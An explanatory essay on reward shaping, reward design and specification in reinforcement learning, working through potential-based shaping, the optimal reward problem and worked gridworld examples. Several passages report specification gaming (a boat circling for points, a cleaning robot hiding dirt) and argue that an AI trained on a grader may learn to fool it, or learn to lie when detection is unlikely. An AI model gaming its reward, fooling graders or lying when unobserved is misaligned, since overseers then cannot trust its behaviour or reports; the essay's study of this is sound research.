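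One of the gridworlds described in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) has a reward that nearly matches the formula for shaping. An item on the way to the goal gives the agent 5 points of visible reward and then randomises 90% of its later actions. If the agent takes the item, the hidden score is R* = R − 5, so the visible reward R is the hidden score plus an extra term of 5, though this term is a trap rather than a learning aid.

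An experiment with a simulated cleaning robot shows that, without the hidden score, an agent that hides dirt can look as good as one that removes some of it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* reports two trained agents that both scored 23 according to a dirt sensor. One hid dirt under rugs and delivered none to the bin. The other, trained with a penalty for such tricks, delivered two of the four units of dirt.

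The broad definition also covers choices that seem to have little to do with what anyone wants. In a later experiment, Popov and colleagues kept the plain reward of 1 for stacked bricks but started each training episode at a random point along the path of an arm that could already do the task. All their agents learned to stack within a million steps, and they could still stack when tested from the ordinary starting positions. Since starting positions are part of the training environment, Krakovna and colleagues' usage implies that the task specification changed, even though Popov and colleagues still wanted the same thing.

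### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

Krakovna and colleagues contrast the specification throughout with the outcome the designer intended, and they call a specification wrong when it fails to capture that intention. The charge that their broad definition leaves no room for error is therefore unfair, but they lack a single vocabulary for the different levels.

Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini distinguished three kinds of specification in 2018, in the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog, which Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. The ideal specification is a perfect description of what the designer wants. The design specification is the objective the designer states for the agent, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the objective one would infer from the agent's behaviour. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from a policy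 research centre at Georgetown University, draws nearly the same distinctions between the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies and what the system does.

| | Ideal | Design | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a bonus of 0.5 | Reach state 3 as soon as possible | 1 for arriving, plus 0.5 for each step right | Go back and forth |
| CoastRunners | Finish the race quickly | The game's score | Circle in the lagoon |
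| Lego bricks | Stack one brick on the other | 1 for stacking, plus a grasping reward measured from the wrong point | Flip the brick |

Both sides can use these terms to describe what went wrong. In the boat race and the corridor, the agent followed a design specification that departed from the ideal. In the brick example, the grasping reward also departed from the ideal, and if stacking still earned more reward, the arm fell short of its design specification too.

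The true reward R has no obvious place in this scheme, because it is written down like a design specification but the learner trains on R + F. On the solution view, R is the specification and F is part of the method for learning to satisfy it. On the specification view, R + F is the design specification, and R, if anyone has written it down, is a way of checking the design against the ideal. Much of this dispute is about the word "specification", since both sides would say that the agent going back and forth has failed and that the designer should change the bonus, not the algorithm.

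They still disagree about how carefully a designer should check a shaping term before training. If the term is part of the solution method, the designer can tune it by experiment, as with a step size, and use the true return to detect a bad choice. If it is part of the specification, it needs the same scrutiny as the main reward. Experiment was good enough for the brick task, because a simulated arm can flip a brick thousands of times without harming anything and the researchers had a sound measure of success. In the boat race, OpenAI had no written measure of success, and the score alone would have suggested that training had gone well. Checking first also matters more when a failed run does real damage.

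Another disputed point is whether R is the fixed standard, as the solution view holds. Skalse and colleagues observe that a reward for a narrow task is itself a proxy for the broader things people value, so by their theorem the pair will be hackable. If so, R is another imperfect design specification. They suggest that reward functions learned from human judgements or behaviour are perhaps best seen as "auxiliaries to policy learning, rather than specifications that should be optimized", though they admit that their strict definition weakens this conclusion. They recommend using such rewards to learn a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deploying it.

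## The view that the whole reward is a training instrument

Skalse and colleagues' suggestion about learned rewards can be extended to every reward a learner receives, including the reward of 1 for reaching state 3. On this view, the designer states the objective outside the reward function, then picks any reward function that produces an agent that meets it. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* notes that researchers have largely assumed that the reward is given as part of the problem. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, dropped that assumption and treated the choice of reward as a problem of its own.

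### Fitness outside the agent, reward inside it

They took the idea from evolution. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce successfully, but what an animal's brain rewards from moment to moment is eating, drinking or playing. Singh and colleagues therefore use two functions. A fitness function F gives a single score to a whole history, meaning everything that happened during an agent's life. A reward function r gives the agent a number at each step, and the agent learns only from r. The best reward function is

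r* = the r in 𝓡 with the highest expected F(h), where h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩ and M ∼ P

Here 𝓡 is the set of reward functions under consideration, P is a distribution over environments, and ⟨A(r), M⟩ stands for agent A learning from r in environment M. The designer scores a candidate reward function by drawing many environments from P, running the agent for its full lifetime in each with that reward, and averaging the fitness of the resulting histories. Later papers call the search for r* the optimal reward problem.

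The formula includes the agent A, so the best reward can differ between learning algorithms. If 𝓡 includes a reward equal to the change in fitness at each step, r* does at least as well as that reward and may do better.

Robotics researchers now use the same structure. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, build on the 2009 formulation and define their problem as finding

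R* ∈ arg max S(L(E, R), I)

I is an instruction in ordinary language, such as one telling a simulated humanoid to walk behind a package and push it to a target. L is the learning algorithm, which turns an environment E and a reward R into a trained policy. S scores how well that policy's behaviour fits the instruction. In both formulas, the reward is only an input to learning, and the objective is the outer function.

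### A penalty for thirst

Singh and colleagues tested the idea with an agent in a 6 × 6 grid that had food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by 1 for each time step on which the agent was not hungry, and eating prevented hunger for one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and after drinking it became thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

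The agent used ordinary Q-learning and lived for 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward function would be a strange statement of what the designer wanted. Fitness does not depend directly on thirst, yet the reward does, and a well-fed agent earns twice as much when it is thirsty. The agent is so rarely well fed that the bottom row may not matter much. The gap of 0.04 in the top row is useful because it draws a hungry agent towards the water. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst, and fitness peaked at a gap of 0.04. Some reward functions rewarded relief from thirst so heavily that the agent ate too rarely.

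The experiment also compared two kinds of reward that express the same goal. One gives a positive number when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, while the other replaces the zero with a small negative number. Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step does not change which policies are better when all lives are equally long, so both kinds rank all policies in the same order and specify the same task. Yet the best reward of the first kind did very poorly as a training signal. According to Singh and colleagues, the likely reason is exploration. The agent's Q-values start near zero, so a small negative reward at each hungry step makes untried actions look better than those it has tried, and it keeps trying new ones.

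*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes an agent that had to open boxes to find food. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of the 54,000 reward functions evaluated penalised a hungry agent less when it had just opened a box. The agent therefore practised finding and opening empty boxes, and could eat as soon as food appeared.

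### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute these gains to the agent's limits. An agent may plan only a few steps ahead, fail to observe something important, or use a wrong model of its surroundings. A reward that differs from the designer's goal can make up for such a limit.

The four-cell corridor shows how this works for planning. Suppose an agent knows the layout, compares its actions by the discounted reward it could collect over the next few steps, and breaks ties at random. The table gives the true return from state 0 when the agent plans with the true reward and when it plans with the bonus of 0.5 for each step to the right.

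| Steps planned ahead | Planning with the true reward | Planning with the bonus added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random moves) | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 3 or more | 0.81 | 0 |

With the true reward, an agent that looks one step ahead sees only zero rewards from states 0 and 1, so it wanders. With the bonus, it steps right, and it doesn't look far enough ahead to see that turning back gives a higher return. An agent that looks three steps ahead from state 2 can go straight to the goal for 1.5, or step back, return and then finish for 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.5 = 1.665. It steps back, and it makes the same choice each time it returns to state 2, so it never reaches the goal.

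The bonus that makes a perfect learner perform badly is therefore as good a reward as any for an agent that plans one or two steps ahead, so whether a reward is a good training signal depends on which agent receives it.

Sorg and colleagues found similar gains in a grid where a simulated bird looks for worms. The bird may have to plan up to eight steps ahead to reach a worm. They searched for the best reward for each planning depth from 0 to 9. Changing the reward made no difference to a bird that moved at random or planned eight or more steps ahead, but it helped greatly at the depths in between. In some cases, a bird with the best reward did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the designer's reward.

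The gain was much larger when the bird could not see the worm from a distance. The grid has three dead-end corridors, and when the bird eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird's model treats the current observation as the full state of the world, so it does not account for which ends the bird has just checked. Singh and colleagues let the bird live for 10,000 steps with a reward made of two parts. One part rewarded eating, and the other was a novelty term, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place.

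| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's own | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The designer wants worms eaten, yet a bird rewarded only for eating does far worse than one that moves at random. Its model keeps predicting food in places where it has eaten before, so it gets stuck. Adding the novelty term to the reward makes the bird search the corridors systematically, but this helps less than fixing its memory. In longer runs by Sorg and colleagues, the bird with the best reward ate 0.0745 worms per step, while a bird that kept track of the places it had checked ate 0.1153.

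These worlds are small, and the experimenters designed most of them to expose a particular limit. Sorg and colleagues also tested an existing standard problem, the acrobot, where a learner must swing the tip of a two-link arm above a line. The designer's reward was −1 per time step, so the aim was to finish quickly. The learner did better with a reward of roughly −0.1 plus the height of the tip, at almost every resolution used to represent its values.

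Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's, and that the gain shrinks as agents become less limited. Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels about human desires. If people fully understood how the world works, evolution would do best to make them want as many descendants as possible, but because their understanding is limited, it helps to make them value eating and sex. The case for rewarding something other than the objective therefore weakens as learners improve, at least when the designer can write down the objective correctly.

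Evaluating 54,000 reward functions takes computing power that the designer could have used for deeper planning. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) takes this into account with agents that divide a limited amount of computation between improving their reward and planning with it. The paper reports that in several small domains and in the board game Othello, these agents beat agents that used all their computation to plan with the designer's reward.

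### Where this differs from the solution view

Bratman and colleagues distinguish between using a reward function to evaluate behaviour and using it to guide behaviour. Conventional reinforcement learning uses one function for both. Knox and colleagues partly separate the two roles by judging an agent by the true reward R but training it on R + F. On the instrument view, the training signal does not have to include R.

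The formula R′ = R + F cannot express this difference, because any reward r equals R + F with F defined as r − R. For the acrobot, F would be 0.9 plus the height of the tip, which cancels most of the designer's penalty for taking time. On the solution view, the best policy under R should remain the best after a shaping term is added. Singh and colleagues reply that this requirement is of limited use when the agent will never reach the best policy. The bird without a memory needs the novelty term for its whole life, so fading it out would leave the bird stuck again.

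The designer's objective must stay fixed under each of these views. Sorg, Singh and Lewis's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* treats the objective reward as part of the problem description and lets the designer choose the agent's reward.

The two views also differ on whether designers should fit the reward to one algorithm. Knox and colleagues criticise designers who do this when they have only one reward function. On the instrument view, a good reward has to suit the agent it trains. The drawback is that upgrading the agent can make the reward harmful, as happens in the corridor when the agent plans three steps ahead instead of two.

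Reusing a tuned reward may be safer when the agent stays the same and only the environment changes. Sorg and colleagues tested this with two more worm-hunting worlds, one with a dark room where the agent could not tell its location and one with a fan that blew it away from the food. In both, the best rewards penalised the agent for visiting places where its model predicted badly. In the windy world, the designer's reward produced 0.0335 worms per step, a reward tuned there produced 0.0806, and one tuned in the dark-room world produced 0.0782.

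### Objectives that no reward function can express

The experiments so far had objectives that a designer could have written as rewards, but some objectives cannot be written that way. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the present state, the action and the next state. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can capture.

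The instruction "always go in the same direction" is one such task. Another involves two choices that have to differ. Suppose a robot puts one ball into each of two boxes, and the designer wants one red ball and one blue ball, in either order. The state records only which box the robot is filling. Let a red ball in the first box earn a and a blue one b, and let a red ball in the second box earn c and a blue one d. The four possible returns, without discounting, are:

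- red, then blue: a + d
- blue, then red: b + c
- red twice: a + c
- blue twice: b + d

The returns of the two acceptable policies sum to a + b + c + d, as do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer chooses. Discounting would only rescale c and d.

The designer can still train the robot. A reward of 1 for a red ball in the first box and 1 for a blue ball in the second gives:

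| Balls | Acceptable to the designer? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Red, then blue | Yes | 2 |
| Red twice | No | 1 |
| Blue twice | No | 1 |
| Blue, then red | Yes | 0 |

This reward misstates the objective because it ranks an acceptable policy last. A designer who judged robots by their return would reject a robot that packed a blue ball and then a red one, although it had done the job. The reward still works as a training signal for a robot that finds the best policy, since that robot packs one ball of each colour.

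A designer can often avoid the problem by describing the state more fully. If the state at the second box also records the colour in the first, a reward of 1 for a different colour captures the task exactly. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, describe efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists, and suggest using them to detect when the state leaves out information the task needs. They doubt that adding everything to the state is practical, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

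Another remedy is to use several reward signals. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proves that several signals together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the boxes example, the designer could count red and blue balls separately and accept any policy that scores at least 1 on each count.

Some objectives require the agent to act at random. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. It shows that no Markov reward makes this the only optimal policy, because if a mixture of actions is optimal, each action in it is also optimal on its own.

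It is harder to say how often this limit affects real objectives. Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, they found some sets that no reward could capture. But people do not choose their goals at random, and a reward can express the objective in the four-cell corridor. The proofs support the narrower claim that an objective and a reward function are different kinds of thing. The designer has to know what is acceptable before anyone can check whether a reward captures it.

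### The chisel and the statue

Singh and colleagues still describe the agent as trying to maximise its own reward, and deny only that this reward must match the designer's goal. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, goes further in his essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, arguing that a trained neural network need not have its reward as a goal.

His argument starts from what a reward does during training. In a simple policy-gradient method, the network's parameters θ change after an action a in state s by

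Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is the step size, G is the return that followed, and the last factor is the direction of parameter change that raises the probability of action a. The return sets the size and sign of the change. A high return strengthens whatever computation in the network led to the action, and after training the network can run without any reward. Turner compares the reward, or the loss function in other kinds of training, to a chisel that carves a network. When someone carves a statue, he writes, "the chisel doesn't have to also look like the finished statue".

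He directs this against a two-step plan for building safe AI. Developers first write an objective that captures what they want (outer alignment), then train a system that adopts that objective as its own (inner alignment). Turner thinks this could end badly even if both steps succeed. Suppose developers want diamonds and train an AI with a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. If the AI adopts the grader's score as its goal, it has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. Turner is 95% confident that such objectives will contain errors of this kind that a highly capable AI can find. He would rather have an AI that bases its decisions on diamonds, even if the reward that trained it was a poor measure of them.

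He also points out that shaping works in animals and in AI, and that people did not get their values by exactly adopting a grading procedure. He thinks a designer who treats a reward only as an encoding of the goal will overlook much of what it does during learning.

A variation on the corridor shows that an agent trained with a reward may not learn to pursue it. The corridor has five cells, the agent starts in the middle, and reaching a lamp at the right-hand end earns a reward of 1. One network might learn to go right, and another to go towards the lamp. Both reach the lamp in two steps, with a return of 0.9, so training does not favour one over the other. If someone later moves the lamp and the reward to the left-hand end, the network that learned to go right will walk away from both.

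### Why the choice of reward still matters

The lamp is also a problem for Turner. The reward function is the same for both networks, so a designer cannot tell from it which one training will produce. To use a reward as a chisel, the designer needs to know how a given reward will change a given network. Turner thinks his view encourages testable predictions about this, but it does not supply them.

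Treating the reward as a training instrument does not make a badly chosen reward safe. A learner that explores will sometimes find behaviour that earns a high reward for the wrong reason, and the policy-gradient update will strengthen that behaviour. In CoastRunners, the boat earned points by circling a lagoon, so training made it more likely to keep circling. The boat fails to finish the race whether the network has a goal of scoring points or only a habit of circling.

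The difficulty is greater when the designer cannot observe everything that matters. Suppose developers penalise an AI only for the lies they detect. If an undetected lie earns a reward of 1 and a detected lie receives a penalty of 10, lying increases the expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 1 in 11. Training then strengthens lying in those situations and weakens it elsewhere. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers the threshold to 1 in 1,001 but does not remove it. A system that never lies and one that lies only when nobody can find out both receive no penalty.

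Searching for a better reward does not necessarily solve this. The reward r* is only the best in the set 𝓡, and every reward in that set might train an agent that the designer would refuse to use. Someone still has to find a kind of reward that can produce a good agent.

Lee and colleagues' experiments show a learner exploiting an omission in its reward. They compared their system with an earlier one, Eureka. Both use a language model to write reward functions as code, train a simulated robot on each, and revise the best. Eureka bases its revisions on numerical statistics, while Lee and colleagues' system also analyses videos of the robot's behaviour. In one task, the instruction was to push a package to a target while staying in contact with it. Eureka's reward produced a humanoid that threw the package to the target, and the benchmark counted this as a success. Across four humanoid tasks,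 the two systems had similar success rates, but Lee and colleagues' system followed the instructions better. GPT-4.1, another AI model, judged instruction-following using five videos of each policy, so that result depends on how well it interprets them.

The thrown package shows that details of the reward affect what a robot learns, which is the practical reason to design rewards with care. It does not show whether the robot has the reward as a goal, because a robot with only a habit of throwing would behave the same way in the simulator where it trained. An experimenter can tell the two apart only by changing the situation after training so that the habit no longer earns the reward, as when someone moves the lamp.

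The designer can also include such changes when choosing the reward, because Singh and colleagues' formula averages fitness over a distribution of environments. If the lamp is at the left end in half of the corridors used to measure fitness, a network that always goes right averages 0.45, while one that goes to the lamp averages 0.9.

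## Whether shaping can leave the objective unchanged

A designer who adds a shaping reward usually wants the best policy to stay the same. In the four-cell corridor, it did with a bonus of 0.1 per step to the right, but a bonus of 0.5 changed it. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell looked for shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged whatever the environment's layout and true reward.

### Rewards from potentials

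The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which usually expresses how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ by action a is then

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a much more promising state and loses reward when it moves back. The bicycle agent had no such penalty for moving back.

The theorem shows that this form is sufficient, in that if F has it, every policy that is optimal under R + F is also optimal under R. The form is also necessary, in that for any F without it, there are some transition probabilities and some true reward for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates both halves of the theorem in its appendix.

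A short sum proves sufficiency. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, and the same happens at every later state. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After N steps, only the two ends remain:

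γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the run goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, and it is also zero if the run ends in a terminal state with a potential of 0. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same.

Klassen presents a second proof, which uses Q-values. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for the best Q-values and regrouping the terms gives the same equation for the shaped problem, so that

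Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount of value, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that this holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

### Potentials in the corridor

Let states 0, 1 and 2 of the corridor have potentials of 0, 0.5 and 1. State 3 ends the episode and has a potential of 0. With the discount factor of 0.9, the moves now pay as follows:

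| Move | Shaping reward | True reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.55 | 0 | −0.55 |
| 1 to 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The straight walk returns 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.81 × 0 = 0.81, exactly as it did without shaping. An agent that goes back and forth between states 2 and 1 also collects 0.81 on its way to state 2. Each round trip from there is worth −0.55 + 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.19, and its return is

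0.81 − 0.81 × 0.19 / (1 − 0.81) = 0

That is also its true return. The agent receives nothing on reaching state 3 because it has already received that reward early, as the 0.45 and the 0.4. If it turns back, it loses what it received early.

The potentials 0, 0.5 and 1 are rough guesses at how good each state is. Klassen explains that the ideal potentials are the states' best attainable values. In this corridor, those are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With these potentials, every step right gives a total reward of 0, while a step left gives an immediate total reward of −0.19 from state 2 and −0.171 from state 1. An agent that maximizes only its next reward would therefore act perfectly.

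A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossed a grid from corner to corner and received a reward of −1 per step. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Ng and colleagues counted the steps to the goal along the grid lines, divided by 0.8 to allow for the random moves, and used the negative of the result as the potential. For a second grid, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, their potential rose with the number of flags collected.

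### Why other bonuses fail somewhere

If the shaping reward F does not come from a potential, two routes between the same two states can earn different total shaping rewards. One can then build an environment in which the agent must choose between those routes, and set the true reward to favour the route with less shaping reward, but by a smaller margin than the shaping difference. Adding F would then change which route is optimal.

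The bonus of 0.1 for each step to the right is harmless in the original corridor, but not in the following world with the same states. In state 0, moving left keeps the agent there and earns a true reward of 0.04. Moving right takes it to state 1, where both actions lead back to state 0 and nothing earns a true reward.

| Behaviour from state 0 | True return | Return with the bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
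| Stay in state 0 | 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Go to state 1 and back for ever | 0 | 0.1 / 0.19 ≈ 0.53 |

The bonus makes a worthless loop the best policy, which shaping with a potential cannot do. Staying in state 0 for two steps and going to state 1 and back both begin and end in state 0, so the discounted shaping rewards add up to −0.19Φ(0) in both cases.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same conclusion without building special cases. He counts how often a policy takes each action in each state, giving later occasions less weight. The transition probabilities tie these counts together, because an agent can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives. When F is potential-based, the counts cancel out of the expected total shaping reward and leave a constant. With other forms of F the counts generally remain, so the designer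 would have to fit F to the particular transition probabilities to keep the optimal policy unchanged.

The necessity half is a statement about all environments at once. Ng and colleagues say that other transformations may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. A designer who knows the original corridor can make such assumptions and safely use a bonus of 0.1.

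### Shaping as a choice of starting values

A Q-learner needs a starting estimate for every action, which the designer can choose freely. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that differ only in how they receive the potential Φ. The first starts with ordinary Q-values, such as zero, and receives the shaping reward in addition to the true reward. The second receives only the true reward but starts with each Q-value higher by Φ(s).

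Suppose one learner receives a shaping reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), while a second receives no shaping reward but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. If both go through the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount. An update depends on the gap between the old estimate for an action and a new one, which is the reward received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. The second learner's old estimate is higher by Φ(s) and its next-state estimate adds an extra γΦ(s′), so its gap grows by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the same amount that the shaping reward adds to the first learner's gap. The two sets of estimates therefore still differ by Φ(s) after any number of updates.

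Here are the estimates for stepping right when both agents walk straight to the goal twice and replace each old estimate with the new one:

| | Shaped learner: states 0, 1, 2 | Learner with raised starting values: states 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| After one walk | 0.45, 0.4, 0 | 0.45, 0.9, 1 |
| After two walks | 0.81, 0.4, 0 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |

Most learners choose an action by comparing the Q-values within a state. Wiewiora shows that adding the same potential to all of these values doesn't change how the learner chooses, whether it always takes the action with the highest value or uses one of the usual rules that add some randomness. The two agents therefore behave identically as well as learning identically. The result also covers Sarsa, the algorithm used in the bicycle experiment.

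A designer can move a potential-based shaping reward out of the reward function and into the algorithm's starting values without changing the agent's behaviour. This is the best evidence for the view that shaping is part of the solution, because starting values belong to the learner. An agent whose estimates begin at 0, 0.5 and 1 has the same task as one whose estimates begin at zero. Where the states are few enough to list, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values this way and leaving the reward unchanged.

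Someone who holds the specification view can accept all of this. R and R + F rank policies identically, so on that view they are two ways of writing the same task. The equivalence still gives a reason to describe the shaping reward as advice, since it shows which setting of the learner would have had the same effect.

The equivalence between potential-based shaping and starting values doesn't support treating other bonuses as part of the algorithm. Experience eventually corrects wrong starting values if the agent keeps exploring, but a bonus of 0.5 stays in the reward however much the agent learns. Defenders of the solution view need another argument for assigning that bonus to the algorithm, such as the need for a fixed standard of success.

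### How an episode ends

The corridor has one exit. With several exits, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can alter the policy, because the agent decides where it finishes. Suppose an agent in a state with a potential of 0 can leave in one step by either of two exits, with a discount factor of 0.9:

| Exit | True return | Potential of the exit | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
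| Y | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 |

Shaping can make the worse of two exits look better. Grześ gives an example in which exits worth 100 and 0 have potentials of 10 and 1,000. The agent prefers the worthless exit whenever the discount factor is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

His earlier remedy, in a 2010 thesis, was to give no shaping reward on the last step. The same problem then occurs one step earlier, because the potential of the state before the exit is left over. Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero does work, because the shaping reward on the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. With that rule, exit Y returns 0.5 and X is the better choice again.

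A time limit can also end an episode, with the agent in any state. Grześ would set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops, even if that state keeps its usual potential in other episodes. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) keeps the usual potential at the time limit, because the state is not really terminal. The leftover potential is discounted, so it is small in long episodes. In the paper's experiments it was at most about 4% of the largest potential, after 324 steps with a discount factor of 0.99.

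The same rule matters when several agents learn together. Researchers then want shaping to preserve the equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no single agent can gain by deviating. Grześ considers a two-move game for two agents, with outcomes worth 10, −10 and 9. If the outcome worth −10 has a large enough potential, heading for that outcome becomes an equilibrium, though it was not one before. Earlier proofs for games had either left out the terminal condition or stated it without justifying it.

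### The same best policy, but different learning

The theorem covers which policies are best, but not how soon a learner finds one, or whether it ever does. The corridor agents that plan only a few steps ahead show how a potential can affect a limited learner. The table gives their true return from state 0 under the true reward, under the potentials 0, 0.5 and 1, and under a misleading potential that is 1 in state 0 and 0 elsewhere.

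| Steps planned ahead | True reward only | Potentials 0, 0.5, 1 | Misleading potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 3 or more | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The sensible potentials help the short-sighted agents and do not harm the others, whereas the plain bonus of 0.5 ruined the behavior of any agent that planned three or more steps ahead. The misleading potential keeps an agent that plans one step ahead in state 0, because leaving would immediately reduce its reward by 1. Both kinds of potential satisfy the theorem, and neither changes the behavior of a sufficiently far-sighted agent.

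Wiewiora's equivalence explains how a valid potential can slow learning. If the starting Q-values are too low, the number of steps an agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If the Q-values are high enough and actions have deterministic outcomes, the number grows only polynomially. A potential can speed up or slow down learning in the same way. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that learning speed depends on the potential, even though the ranking of policies does not.

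Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this on a 9 × 9 grid. A line of wall or lava divided the start from the goal, with one opening whose position changed between episodes. Walking into lava ended the episode with no reward. The agent saw only a square of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells and had no memory. It learned with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts a neural network's policy directly. The telescoping argument still applies to such an agent because it holds for any path, however the agent chose it.

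They compared two potentials. One was the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores obstacles, and the other was the length of the shortest open path. Both were negative, rising from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Each combination had ten runs, and the score is the average success rate over the whole of training, from 0 to 1:

| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
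|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped in the lava grids, where the unshaped agent mostly failed because it could not find the opening. With the larger view, the advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant. The straight-line potential made no clear difference in the lava grids, and it slowed learning in the wall grid with the smaller view. In a control condition, the agent received a plain bonus for every move toward the goal and no penalty for moving away, and it failed to learn the task in all 20 runs.

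The rule that terminal states must have a potential of 0 had the side effect of rewarding the agent for stepping into lava. Lava is terminal, and 0 is higher than the potential of any cell the agent can stand in. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earns a shaping reward of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of episodes ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 29% under the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping. Deaths in a simulated grid are harmless, but a designer training a real robot could not dismiss them just because the best policy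 avoids them.

In the wall grid with the smaller view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, and the agent moved in loops. A possible cause was a small reward for standing still. At the start, where the potential is −1, each step spent standing still earns 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01. With discounting, the rewards for standing still forever sum to 1, the same as the shaping rewards for walking to the goal, so the theorem holds. Without discounting, the failed runs collected more reward in an episode that timed out (2.51 to 2.77) than in one that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

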